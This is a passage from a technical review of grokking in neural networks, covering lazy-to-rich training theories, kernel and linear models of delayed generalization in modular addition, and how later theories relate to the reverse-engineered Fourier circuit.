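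The multiplication table shows more clearly how poor a lazy solution can be. The researchers built a 97 × 97 table whose entries are proportional to i × j, with no remainders taken, and trained a network on 5% of the entries. They proved that in the lazy period such a network predicts zero for every unseen entry unless its mirror image was in the training data. The training loss fell within about ten steps, while the error on the other entries stayed high for about a million steps.

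Which solution generalizes better depends on the task. In one example, the network classified points with 100,000 coordinates, of which only three mattered. The early solution spreads weight over many coordinates and would need on the order of 300,000 examples to generalize. The late solution concentrates weight on a few coordinates and needs on the order of 100 examples, ignoring constants. The network grokked when trained on 256 examples.

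Lyu and colleagues produced the reverse case with data whose two classes lie far apart along a direction that involves all the coordinates. Such data suit the early solution but not the late one. The network reached 100% accuracy on unseen points, then dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. They call this drop misgrokking. Varma and colleagues had to remove training examples to make networks lose their generalization, but here continued training on the same data was enough.

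The theory assumes two classes and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU neurons used in the modular addition experiment. It also does not establish whether modular addition has a lazy solution that generalizes poorly and a rich one that generalizes well.

### Why a lazy network fails at modular addition

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a lazy network of moderate width can fit its training data perfectly but cannot predict the rest of the addition table well. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, the design Gromov had used.

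In a very wide network with one-hot inputs and random starting weights, the kernel's value for two pairs depends only on whether their first numbers match and whether their second numbers match. Training on 5 + 1 = 6 therefore raises the score of 6 for every other pair that starts with 5.

Now let 5 + 4 modulo 7 be unseen. The other pairs that start with 5 have the answers 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and so do the other pairs that end with 4. The right answer, 2, is missing from both lists because each answer occurs only once in every row and column of the table. Training on these pairs raises the scores of wrong answers but never the score of the right one, so the lazy network should do worse than chance. In the modular arithmetic runs of Kumar and colleagues, accuracy on unseen pairs was zero while the network memorized.

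(The argument does not cover networks that share weights between the two numbers, as transformers do. There an unseen sum can gain from its mirror image in the training set, as in the run of He and colleagues.)

The theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues covers every kernel learner that performs equally well, on average, when the names of the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers are each shuffled in a different way. A network with one-hot inputs and random starting weights has this symmetry, so a lazy one must do equally well, on average, on all the shuffled tables. But its predictions are weighted sums of a limited set of functions, which depend only on the kernel and the training inputs. No such set can closely approximate all the shuffled tables.

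Counting dimensions gives a rough estimate of this limit, but it is not the paper's proof. A table of p scores for each of p² pairs has p³ entries. With n training pairs, a lazy network's predictions lie in a space of at most np dimensions. Once the average is removed, the shuffled tables spread evenly over (p − 1)³ dimensions. On average, the network can therefore capture at most np/(p − 1)³ of a table, which is close to the training fraction. With the 3,830 training pairs used by Nanda and colleagues, this upper limit is 31%. The network could do about as well by storing the training answers and giving a score of zero everywhere else.

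The theorem states that when a network trains on less than some fixed but unspecified share of all pairs, its expected squared error over the whole table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. This does not bound accuracy, because a network can have a large squared error and still give the right answer its highest score every time. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem. The argument about rows and columns suggests that accuracy is poor too, but only for very wide networks with separate weights for the two numbers.

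### Fewer pairs with small weights

For rich training, Mohamadi and colleagues considered networks that fit the training data with small weights, and measured the size of the weights by the largest one. They chose this measure because other work suggests that Adam and AdamW, the optimizers used in most grokking experiments, favour solutions whose largest weight is small.

They studied modular addition in two forms. In the classification form, the network receives a pair and gives 113 scores, as in the earlier sections. In the regression form, it receives a pair and one candidate answer, and learns to output p if the candidate is right and 0 otherwise. This form has p³ possible examples. The table shows how the required number of examples grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

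| Form of the task | Lazy training | Rich training with small weights | Modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | p² | 1,442,897 against 12,769 |
| Classification | p² | p^(5/3) | 12,769 against about 2,640 |

A network that generalizes from p^(5/3) pairs needs a smaller share of the table as p grows. If p becomes ten times as large, the table grows a hundredfold but the number of pairs needed grows only 46-fold. The theorem is little help for a particular p, though, because its error bound is proportional to the square root of p^(5/3)/n. That square root is still 0.71 when n is twice p^(5/3), before including the constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that the transformer of Nanda and colleagues should generalize from 3,830 pairs.

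The bounds are useful only if a network with small weights can solve the task. To prove that one exists, Mohamadi and colleagues wrote down the weights of a network with 8p neurons that makes no errors and has no weight larger than 1. They built it from sines and cosines, taking inspiration from Gromov's formula and the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Wider networks can solve the task with even smaller weights. For instance, copying each neuron eight times and halving all the weights leaves the output unchanged, because each neuron's contribution is proportional to the cube of its weights.

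This doesn't prove that training finds such a network. The experiments used plain gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight, and, as the theory requires, the largest weight after training did not grow with p. For classification, Mohamadi and colleagues also cite Lyu and Li's result that gradient descent increases the margin relative to the size of the weights. That result measures size by the ordinary norm, while the new bound uses the largest weight, so the two do not match exactly. Mohamadi and colleagues also report that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to reach Gromov's solution, contrary to his claim.

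Measurements of the kernel during training support the explanation of the delay. In both forms of the task, the kernel changed very little until the network had fitted its training data, and far more afterwards. Smaller starting weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy but made both improve more slowly.

### A drift from one solution to another

The theorems so far describe where the network is before and after the switch. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the path between the two points. It assumes only a smooth loss and weight decay close to zero, and does not require a homogeneous network or large starting weights.

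Many settings of a large network's weights usually fit the training data, and these settings form a continuous surface. In the first stage of training, weight decay is too weak to matter, and gradient descent moves the weights to a point on this surface. In the second stage, which begins at a time of order 1/λ, the loss gradient keeps the weights on the surface while weight decay moves them along it towards a smaller norm.

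Suppose a model has two weights and is trained only to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2. If it starts at (3, 0), gradient descent moves it to the nearest solution, (2.5, −0.5). Weight decay then moves it along the line of solutions to (1, 1), which has the smallest norm. The sum stays almost exactly 2 during this second stage, so the training loss stays near zero while the weights change a great deal.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a network to complete a 20 × 20 matrix from half of its entries. The matrix was built from three independent components. The network fitted the known entries by a time of about 1, but it used too many components. All but three began to shrink at a time of around 100, and by about 10,000 the network had recovered the full matrix.

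The theorem doesn't imply that the solution with the smaller norm generalizes better. Boursier and colleagues appeal to the common observation that it often does, but the misgrokking example shows that it sometimes doesn't. The theorem also doesn't cover classification with the usual loss, because after a perfect fit the weights can grow without limit and never settle on a surface of solutions.

Boursier and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires weight decay. Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without it, but the disagreement depends on what counts as fitting the training data. Once the training loss reaches zero, plain gradient descent stops changing the weights, so the network can't improve. In the modular arithmetic network of Kumar and colleagues, training accuracy was perfect after 2,000 epochs, but the training loss was still about 0.06, so the remaining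 error still changed the weights. The loss kept falling, and the network generalized between epochs 3,000 and 4,000.

### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Weight decay can itself keep some error alive. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the fact that weight decay pulls the outputs of a homogeneous network slightly below their targets, even when every training answer is correct. The pull is not equal for all patterns of outputs. For a network with one hidden layer and squared error, the share of a pattern that remains as error is

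2λ/(q + 2λ),

where q is the kernel's eigenvalue for that pattern. With λ = 0.001, a pattern with q = 1 keeps an error of 0.2%, and one with q = 0.002 keeps 50%. The patterns that the current features represent worst have the most error left, and therefore the most left to learn.

This error then changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues simplify the process by following a single wave from the Fourier description of modular addition. Let y be the size of the wave in the targets, r the error that remains in it and a the strength with which the error changes the kernel. The two quantities then change at these rates:

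- r changes at the rate −(q + 2λ)r − 2λy.
- q changes at the rate −ar − 2λq.

The output falls short of its target, so r is negative and the term −ar makes q grow, while weight decay shrinks it. Since r adjusts quickly, it stays close to the value at which its own rate is zero. Putting that value into the second equation gives a rate of

2λ × (ay/(q + 2λ) − q).

Everything is multiplied by λ, so the kernel changes over a time of order 1/λ. The delay in training steps is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). The wave stops growing when q reaches √(λ² + ay) − λ. Stronger weight decay lowers this limit, and above a certain strength the wave stays too weak for the network to generalize.

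To test the prediction, the researchers trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. The step at which accuracy on unseen pairs passed 10% was proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), as predicted. Networks in different regions of the grid memorized without generalizing, grokked, or failed to fit the training data. A smaller grid of transformers showed the same scaling, though transformers are not homogeneous. In a separate network trained modulo 97, the kernel became more wave-like between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and much of this change came after training accuracy had levelled off.

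The scaling is weak evidence for this mechanism in particular. Lyu and colleagues and Boursier and colleagues also predict a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, and Pracher and colleagues point out that models with fixed features can show the same timing. The researchers also fitted the boundaries between the regions to the grid, so these curves are not independent predictions. The changes in the kernel are more specific evidence, because the kernel of a model with fixed features would not change. But the theory assumes that a is positive, meaning that the remaining error strengthens the wave, and it ignores interactions between the waves.

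### Adaptive optimizers

Most of these proofs describe plain gradient descent with tiny steps. Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and is used for most networks in grokking research. Kumar and colleagues say that the role of such optimizers remains poorly understood. When they added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, their polynomial model still fitted linear functions first and learned features later, but its loss curves became bumpier.

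The transition from lazy to rich training explains grokking in transformers less easily. Kumar and colleagues compared the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues with its linear approximation during training. The approximation stopped matching the transformer early, although the transformer still grokked. They attribute the mismatch to weight decay and suggest that AdamW's early behaviour may contribute. They conclude that the switch from lazy to rich training is a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer kept nearly the same kernel until it had fitted its training pairs, but they used plain gradient descent and almost no regularization.

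Nanda and colleagues' training settings also make a long lazy period unlikely. Lyu and colleagues assume that weight decay is weak, but in the 1,400 steps the network took to memorize the training pairs, Nanda and colleagues' weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to a quarter of their size. Lyu and colleagues' formula is for plain gradient descent, so it allows only a rough comparison. With weights that shrink by a thousandth per step, a switch at step 9,400 would require starting weights about 12,000 times larger than the size at which lazy training ends. The delay in that transformer is easier to explain by slow changes after lazy training ended, like those that Boursier and colleagues and Pracher and colleagues describe.

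## Delayed generalization without a Fourier circuit

Models can generalize late without Fourier features, or any learned features. Researchers have found similar delays in networks trained on images, in linear models without hidden neurons, and in kernel machines trained without gradient descent on weights. Each case limits the scope of at least one explanation developed for modular addition.

### Images, reviews and molecules

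The first cases came from Liu and colleagues, who attributed the delay to the norm of the weights. They trained networks with the norm held at different fixed values and plotted the loss against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, falling to zero and staying there at all larger norms, while the test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm w_c. A network that starts far above w_c fits its training data at a large norm, where the test loss is high, and generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk the weights. This takes a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/λ, where w₀ is the starting norm and λ is the strength of weight decay. Lyu and colleagues later proved a formula of the same form for the time at which lazy training ends.

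With ordinary settings, networks trained on images show no delay in generalizing. Liu and colleagues produced a delay on handwritten digits by keeping only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarging the starting weights. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted its training data within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000, without a sharp jump. On molecules, tripling the starting weights led to a sudden drop in test loss around step 10,000, even without weight decay.

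Liu and colleagues also explained why generalization is delayed on addition even without enlarged weights. A better internal representation raises accuracy from 95% to 100% on images but from chance to 100% on addition, so overfitting with a poor representation lowers accuracy far more on addition.

The norm matters less than these experiments suggested, since Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on digits by lowering the output scale instead.

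### A linear model that groks

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) went further in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* and removed the hidden neurons. A "teacher" with fixed random weights T labels each input, a vector of random numbers, with a weighted sum of its coordinates. A "student" of the same form, with weights S and no features to learn, learns to imitate the teacher by gradient descent on the squared error.

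All the errors come from the difference D = S − T. The test loss is the squared length of D, so it weights errors in every direction equally. The training loss is DᵀΣD, where the matrix Σ describes how much the training inputs vary in each direction. In a finite sample, the inputs vary little in some directions by chance. If the variation in a direction is ν, the student's error there shrinks as e^(−2ηνt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. The squared error in that direction is multiplied by ν in the training loss but not in the test loss. A direction with ν = 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as long to learn as one with ν = 1, and an error of the same size adds a hundredth as much to the training loss. The training loss can be tiny while errors in the directions with small ν are still large.

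The size of the gap depends on r, the number of input coordinates divided by the number of training examples. When r is below 1, the test loss late in training is about

training loss / (1 − √r)².

At r = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. The student outputs a number, so Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. Accuracy reaches 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. When training accuracy gets there at r = 0.9, the test loss is still about 95ε, and only about 8% of test answers count as correct. For a very strict threshold, test accuracy reaches 95% later than training accuracy by

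−ln(1 − √r) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 40 steps at r = 0.1 and about 56,000 at r = 0.9.

The student's test loss is already falling before its test accuracy jumps, and it does not change abruptly at the jump. The accuracy jumps because most of the answers cross the threshold within a short time. Levi and colleagues therefore call the jump an artifact of the accuracy measure and warn against reading it as a change from memorization to understanding. Their result shows that a delay followed by a jump is not sufficient evidence of two competing circuits. It also shows that a model can grok without weight decay or a change in its features.

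The warning applies less to modular addition. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the loss on unseen pairs also stayed flat and then fell suddenly, so the jump doesn't come from the accuracy measure alone. Levi and colleagues say their mechanism is "clearly not a general theory of grokking", and that it produces neither a test loss that first rises nor special structure in the weights. They did test a network of Gromov's design on addition modulo 48, training on 50 to 90% of the table. The delay was roughly proportional to 1/(r − c)², as in the linear model near r = 1, but they had to fit the constant c to the data. Many steeply falling curves would fit about as well over such a short range.

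### Ridge regression

When a linear model has more weights than training examples, some directions do not appear in the training data. Gradient descent never corrects the errors there, so the test loss stays high. In ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, weight decay slowly removes the contribution of the random starting weights in those directions.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) uses this to prove that all three stages of grokking occur: early overfitting, a long period of poor generalization, and eventually a small test loss. Its model can apply any fixed transformation to its inputs, which lets it represent curved functions, but training changes only the weights on the transformed inputs. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the part of the weights that the data don't constrain by 1 − ηλ, while the constrained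 part converges much faster.

In their standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, their formulas imply that the model fits the training data by about step 1,500 and generalizes no earlier than about step 12,000. Dividing the weight decay by ten would raise the second bound to about 120,000 steps and leave the first unchanged. Larger starting weights also lengthen the delay, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their size. In experiments, two-layer networks with all weights trained responded similarly to these settings.

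The word "generalization" overstates what the model learns in these experiments. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates with a variance of 1/1,000 each, and the teacher's weights have a norm of 1. A model that predicts zero for every input therefore has a test loss of 0.001, well below the 0.01 that Xu and colleagues count as generalizing. The late improvement comes mostly from the fading influence of the random initial weights. The two-layer networks likewise had to learn the zero function. The theorem does cover harder targets, given enough examples.

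The features here never change, so the proof confirms that a delay inversely proportional to weight decay is not evidence of a switch from lazy to rich training. Xu and colleagues also point out that earlier work had not proved the full sequence for such a switch. They tried to prove it and found it hard to show even that the network overfits.

### One useful feature among many useless ones

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a model in which several causes of delay can be switched on separately. Each input contains one core feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) times a small number s, and d nuisance features of pure noise. The model's output is

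u v × (core feature) + w · (nuisance features),

and it learns u, v and w by minimizing squared error. Because the core feature is weak and its coefficient is a product of two numbers that start small, that coefficient grows slowly. The nuisance weights w grow quickly and fit the training labels by exploiting chance correlations.

On new inputs the nuisance features only add noise, in proportion to the norm of w. Test accuracy therefore depends on the ratio of the core feature's contribution, θ = s u v, to that norm. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, θ has to reach about 0.83 before test accuracy reaches 95%. As θ grows, the nuisance weights have less left to fit, so they shrink even without weight decay.

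Weight decay can even prevent generalization here, because it also shrinks u and v. With s = 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001, θ settles at about 0.9, which is enough for the model to generalize. With a weight decay of 0.001, θ falls to zero and the model never generalizes.

The delay takes a different form when the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples. With 395 nuisance features, θ gets close to 1, but the data cover some directions so weakly that the components of w along them take far longer to shrink. Levi and colleagues analysed this slow process. With more nuisance features than examples, the model can fit the labels completely using noise, and test accuracy ends at chance.

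Like Gromov's network, the model can grok without weight decay. As in the lazy-to-rich account, it fits the training data quickly and then slowly learns the useful feature, but it does so without a neural tangent kernel that stays fixed and then changes. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may reflect a similar separation between fast and slow processes. However, their model receives the useful feature as an input and only has to amplify it, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its useful features, which is the hardest part of that task.

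### Modular addition without a neural network

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) kept the task and removed the neural network. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. A kernel machine normally has fixed features, but a procedure called the recursive feature machine lets it change them by repeating three steps:

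1. Fit the training data exactly, by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Measure how strongly the outputs respond to a small change in each input entry. Multiply the responses for every two entries, and average over the training examples. The result is a matrix called the average gradient outer product.
3. Take the square root of this matrix, M, and use it to redefine similarity, for instance as (x · Mx′)² for inputs x and x′.

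The procedure does use gradients, but they are gradients with respect to the inputs. No step adjusts weights gradually to reduce a loss.

The researchers ran it on addition modulo 61, with the two one-hot vectors joined end to end. The training loss was zero at every iteration. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly moved. Then the test loss fell and test accuracy rose quickly to 100%. The score of the right answer showed the same sudden change, so averaging over the 61 outputs was not hiding steady progress.

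Meanwhile, stripes were appearing in M, whose rows and columns stand for the 61 values of a followed by the 61 values of b. The block that links the two numbers became circulant, meaning that its entries depended only on the difference between the row and column numbers modulo 61. The researchers also call the mirror-image pattern circulant. The block's distance from a perfectly circulant one shrank almost steadily over the first ten iterations, while the test loss was mostly flat.

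A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the stripes help. If two training pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) share no number, their similarity is, apart from a constant, the square of c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b), where c gives the entry for each difference. When the pairs have the same sum, the two differences are equal, so the two entries are too. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 both make 2, and the differences 5 − 6 and 3 − 4 are both −1. When the sums differ, the two entries are unrelated. If the entries vary randomly around zero, the square is therefore twice as large on average when the sums agree. The kernel at the first iteration has no such stripes, so it fails for the same reason as the kernel of a lazy network.

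Circulant matrices also connect kernel machines to the Fourier algorithm. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix gives a wave of the same frequency, so the discrete Fourier transform reduces the matrix to a list of factors, one per frequency. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks computes the same function as the Fourier algorithm, even on inputs that are not one-hot. Their proof assumes a separate, hand-chosen matrix for each of the p answers and training on the full table. The recursive feature machine learns one shared matrix from part of the table, and for that case the equivalence remains a conjecture. The algorithm in the theorem also uses every frequency, while the transformer uses only five.

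Two further experiments support the importance of the stripes. An ordinary Gaussian kernel learned addition from inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix, and did better than the recursive feature machine. One-hidden-layer neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on the original ones. Even a random circulant matrix encodes the order in which the numbers wrap around, which is information about the task that one-hot vectors lack.

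Mallinar and colleagues conclude that explanations specific to neural networks, such as circuit efficiency, cannot explain grokking in general. They also see no switch from lazy to rich training, because the features improve from the start. Most measures of feature learning also improved early in their neural networks, although the stripes for addition and subtraction appeared after a delay.

Other models can grok for other reasons, but this doesn't refute circuit efficiency as an explanation of grokking in networks trained with weight decay. Ungrokking is still good evidence for that explanation. The kernel machine is also biased toward small solutions, because it selects the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data exactly. But this bias applies in full at every iteration, so it can't cause the delay, which comes from the time needed to improve the features.

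### One phenomenon or several

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, favour a single mechanism, suggesting that grokking can occur in any model that searches for a solution by weighing error against complexity. They observed it in Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic kernel models, on the parity of three bits with 37 irrelevant coordinates added. They also observed it in a linear model, but only with two training points and starting weights that strongly favoured the irrelevant inputs. In both kinds of model, the delay disappeared when they removed the complexity term. When they added random bits to the inputs of modular arithmetic tasks, the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits.

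Miller and colleagues do not claim that a complexity penalty is always necessary, and the linear students of Levi and colleagues grokked without one. In all the cases, though, a fast process fits the training data, and a slower one that barely shows in the training loss determines performance on new data. The slow process differs from model to model.

| Model | Do its features change? | Does it need weight decay? | What makes it slow |
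|---|---|---|---|
| Linear student (Levi and colleagues) | No | No, if examples outnumber input coordinates | Directions that the training data barely cover |
| Ridge regression (Xu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Weight decay has to erase the random start |
| Core and nuisance features (Gning and Dohmatob) | Only in strength | No | The useful feature is weak |
| Recursive feature machine (Mallinar and colleagues) | Yes | No | Features need several rounds of improvement |

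These differences matter in practice because the same change to training can have opposite effects on different models. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 shortens the delay roughly tenfold in the ridge regression example, but it prevents Gning and Dohmatob's model from generalizing at all. A theory of "grokking" therefore can't predict the same effect for every model.

Whether a model groks can depend on the choice of test data. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, describes work by Das and colleagues on a linear classifier that finds the right direction quickly but corrects its constant term slowly. There is usually no delay on ordinary test data, but one appears when many test points lie close to the class boundary. Leon also cites a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, which found that support for each explanation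 of grokking varies across tasks, architectures and training settings. In Leon's view, some of these explanations may be compatible because they describe the same process at different levels.

That is plausible for accounts of the same network, such as circuit formation and the growth of waves in the kernel. It is much less plausible for accounts of a transformer and a linear student, because the linear student has no circuits to form. The evidence favours using "grokking" as the name of a learning curve that several mechanisms can produce.

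Linear mechanisms cannot fully explain delayed generalization in modular addition, because a model with one-hot inputs and fixed features cannot predict most of the addition table. They may still explain part of the delay. In the networks of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, the hidden neurons had good enough features well before the output weights used them. Learning output weights for such features is close to the problem that the linear models describe.

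## What each theory took from the reverse-engineered circuit

A model can generalize late without any periodic patterns in its weights, so a theory can explain the delay without mentioning them. Most of the theories in the preceding sections appeared after the Fourier algorithm became public in August 2022, but only some of them needed it.

### Four kinds of dependence

A theory can depend on the reverse-engineered circuit in four ways:

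- The circuit prompted the work. Researchers took up a question because someone had found waves in a trained network. Dates, introductions and acknowledgements can show this, as can later remarks by the researchers about their motives.
- The circuit is the thing explained. The theory concludes that training should produce waves.
- The circuit is a premise. The argument uses waves as a step toward another conclusion, such as how many training pairs a network needs.
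- The circuit is the test bed. Researchers try the theory on the network that Nanda and colleagues took apart, or use waves to sort or measure networks of their own.

If the reverse engineering had been wrong, a theory that the circuit only prompted would be unaffected, but a theory built to explain the circuit would explain something that doesn't exist. A proof that assumes the circuit would have a gap, and experiments that used waves to measure networks would need repeating.

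A paper can cite Nanda and colleagues without relying on the circuit they reverse-engineered. Kumar and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues for the transformer they test, for data on weight decay, for the view that grokking is a sudden emergent change, and as a precedent for studying loss instead of accuracy. None of these uses depends on the reverse-engineered algorithm being correct. Power and colleagues introduced modular addition as a grokking task, and Nanda and colleagues introduced the one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. A paper can borrow the task or the network without using any of the reverse-engineering results.

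### From a ring of numbers to an algorithm

The theory of lazy training dates from 2018 and 2019, before Power and colleagues reported grokking in January 2022. Their plot of the output weights showed the numbers arranged in a ring.

In *Towards understanding grokking* (May 2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues found a circular embedding in a network trained on modular arithmetic, according to Kumar and colleagues. Gromov describes their network as an encoder, which turns symbols into vectors, followed by a decoder, which computes the answer. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between the two. Their toy model, which follows only the embeddings, predicts how much data a network needs in order to grok fairly quickly. By then, researchers had seen numbers on a circle and had a theory in which the delay comes from learning a good representation, but they did not yet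 know how a network gets from two points on the circle to an answer.

Two other explanations also predate the discovery of the algorithm. In June 2022, Thilak and colleagues attributed grokking to instabilities in adaptive optimizers. Millidge suggested that training moves at random among the weights that fit the training data, in which case the jump in test accuracy would happen by chance. In July 2022, Barak and colleagues published experiments on a different task, parity, that gave evidence against random search.

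Nanda and Lieberum posted their analysis on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in August 2022. According to Gromov, their main claims are that a one-layer transformer learns an algorithm that people can read out of its weights, that grokking requires regularization, and that it should not happen with unlimited data. In October 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark published their experiments with enlarged starting weights.

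Gromov's paper followed on 6 January 2023. It cites the August post and disputes the claim about regularization, because his networks grokked under plain gradient descent without any. A week later, Nanda and colleagues published their full paper, which repeats that grokking did not occur without regularization and does not mention Gromov in its review of earlier work on grokking. Each claim holds for the networks its authors trained, which differed in design, loss and optimizer.

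The algorithm first appeared in the August post, and Gromov was the first to give an explicit formula for the weights. It is unclear whether he would have found the formula without the post. Neither Nanda nor Lieberum is among the 17 people he acknowledges, but he had read and summarized their analysis. His solution also differs from the transformer's because it uses random phases and every frequency instead of five. Anyone who knew of the ring could have tried cosines as weights, so the post coming first doesn't show that he needed it.

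Varma and colleagues posted their theory in September 2023, Kumar and colleagues in October, and Morwani and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues in November. Mohamadi and colleagues followed in 2024, Kunin and colleagues in 2025, and He, Marchetti and Pracher and their colleagues in 2026.

### Theories that explain the waves

Morwani, Kunin, Marchetti, He and their colleagues try to explain why trained networks contain waves, without assuming that they do. They start from a network, a loss or a norm and prove that each neuron will settle on a single frequency. They use Fourier analysis as a mathematical tool that suits any problem in which numbers wrap around.

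In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the role of Fourier features in algebraic tasks as a discovery of interpretability research that stimulated theorists. They cite three papers as examples, one each by Morwani, Kunin and Marchetti and their colleagues. Kunin co-wrote two of the three, so for those two, one of the researchers is describing where the problem came from, which is better evidence than a citation in an introduction.

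These theories explain networks closer to Gromov's than to the transformer. Most of the theorems do not cover the transformer's five frequencies or its attention heads, so later corrections to the original algorithm, such as the Pizza and the doubled phases, did not undermine them. The only finding they needed from the circuit was that neurons carry waves of a single frequency, and that finding has held up best.

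Theorists who know the answer in advance can look for assumptions that lead to it. Morwani and colleagues measured the size of the weights by the L2,3 norm instead of the L2 norm, which weight decay penalizes. Mohamadi and colleagues report that both they and Morwani's team had difficulty proving results for the L2 norm, and that each team then chose another. With the L2 norm, a network with a trainable embedding probably does better with a few frequencies than with all of them, so the choice of norm affects the conclusion. The theorems are more convincing where they predict something nobody had looked for. Kunin and colleagues predicted the order in which a network learns frequencies when the input contains them in unequal amounts, and their small networks followed that order.

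Gromov's paper doesn't fit neatly into any of the four descriptions. Part of it responds to the August post, giving a counterexample to one of the post's claims. A reader can check the formula he constructed with trigonometric identities, without knowing anything about trained networks. He also derived his measure of how concentrated the weights are on single frequencies by comparing trained weights with the ones his formula gives.

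### Circuit efficiency

The central idea of Varma and colleagues concerns efficient and inefficient circuits, which a network that classifies images can also have. The idea does not involve waves, and their simulation contained no neural network.

Nanda and colleagues anticipated the idea in an appendix, where they speculated that only the memorizing solution grows more complex with more training pairs. Reverse engineering made this plausible, since the Fourier circuit uses the same weights to add any two numbers, whether or not the pair was in the training set. Varma and colleagues also used the circuit's predicted waves to select their generalizing networks.

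That check matters less for the theory than it may seem, because the comparison of norms was also their least tidy result. Ungrokking, the best evidence for the theory, can be measured by accuracy on unseen pairs alone, without any Fourier analysis.

Kumar and colleagues also use the word "circuit" in their rival account. In an appendix, they translate the theory of Varma and colleagues into their own terms. They treat the memorizing and generalizing circuits as lazy and rich training, and the early strength of the memorizing circuit as the network's lazy start. They reject only the claim that the network switches because the generalizing circuit is more efficient. The translation is loose, since a lazy network is defined by how its weights move and a circuit by what its weights compute.

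### Kumar and colleagues, and a transformer without its waves

Kumar and colleagues use no Fourier quantity in their main text or appendices. They track the loss, the weight norm, how well the starting kernel matches the targets, and two averages of the weights in their polynomial model. They mention restricted and excluded loss only once, in a list of earlier work that used measures other than accuracy.

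Their stated motives point to other sources. They chose polynomials because earlier theory had shown that feature-learning networks need far fewer examples than kernel methods. They name Barak and colleagues' study of parities, which appeared the month before the August post, as the earlier grokking study closest to their own. Their modular addition network, like Gromov's, has one hidden layer and learns by plain gradient descent on squared error. They say their results agree with his and thank him for discussions. Their acknowledgements don't include any of the five researchers who reverse-engineered the transformer.

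They also explain why they set the algorithm aside. They divide earlier research on grokking into studies of how networks represent modular arithmetic and studies of weight norms. They argue that the geometry of representations can be studied only after fixing one task, often one with a natural geometric structure. Because other networks grok on other data, they call algorithmic tasks "neither sufficient nor necessary" for grokking.

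Kumar and colleagues took the transformer and two measurements from Nanda and colleagues. The first measurement is the sum of squared weights, which rises steeply early in training. They cite this rise when discussing why the transformer soon departs from its linear approximation. The second is that increasing weight decay tenfold shortened the time to generalization about tenfold. They connect this to a theorem by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, under which weight decay changes the neural tangent kernel at a rate proportional to its strength, and conclude that their theory predicts the size of the effect exactly. This conclusion is too strong, because ridge regression has the same dependence on weight decay even though its features never change.

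The paper could have used the waves to test its account, but it did not. If the transformer is lazy while it memorizes, it should fit the training pairs without the features it later uses. The excluded loss of Nanda and colleagues is consistent with this, since the network memorized without relying on the key frequencies. It doesn't prove laziness, because other features could have changed in that time. The same measure also shows that, after memorizing, the network relied more and more on those frequencies for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. The features were therefore already changing during most of the delay, and a late end to lazy training cannot explain that part of it.

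### Lyu and colleagues

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues do not depend on the reverse-engineered circuit, and neither the theorems nor the worked examples involve numbers on a circle. Modular addition appears only as an experiment, which uses the task but none of the findings from inside networks trained on it.

### Mohamadi and colleagues, where waves enter a proof

Mohamadi and colleagues took their framework from the two lazy-to-rich papers of late 2023. They call it the most promising explanation of grokking. One of them, Zhiyuan Li, had also worked on the paper by Lyu and colleagues. They ask why networks of many designs fail at modular addition while the networks are lazy, and how weak regularization later leads them to features that generalize.

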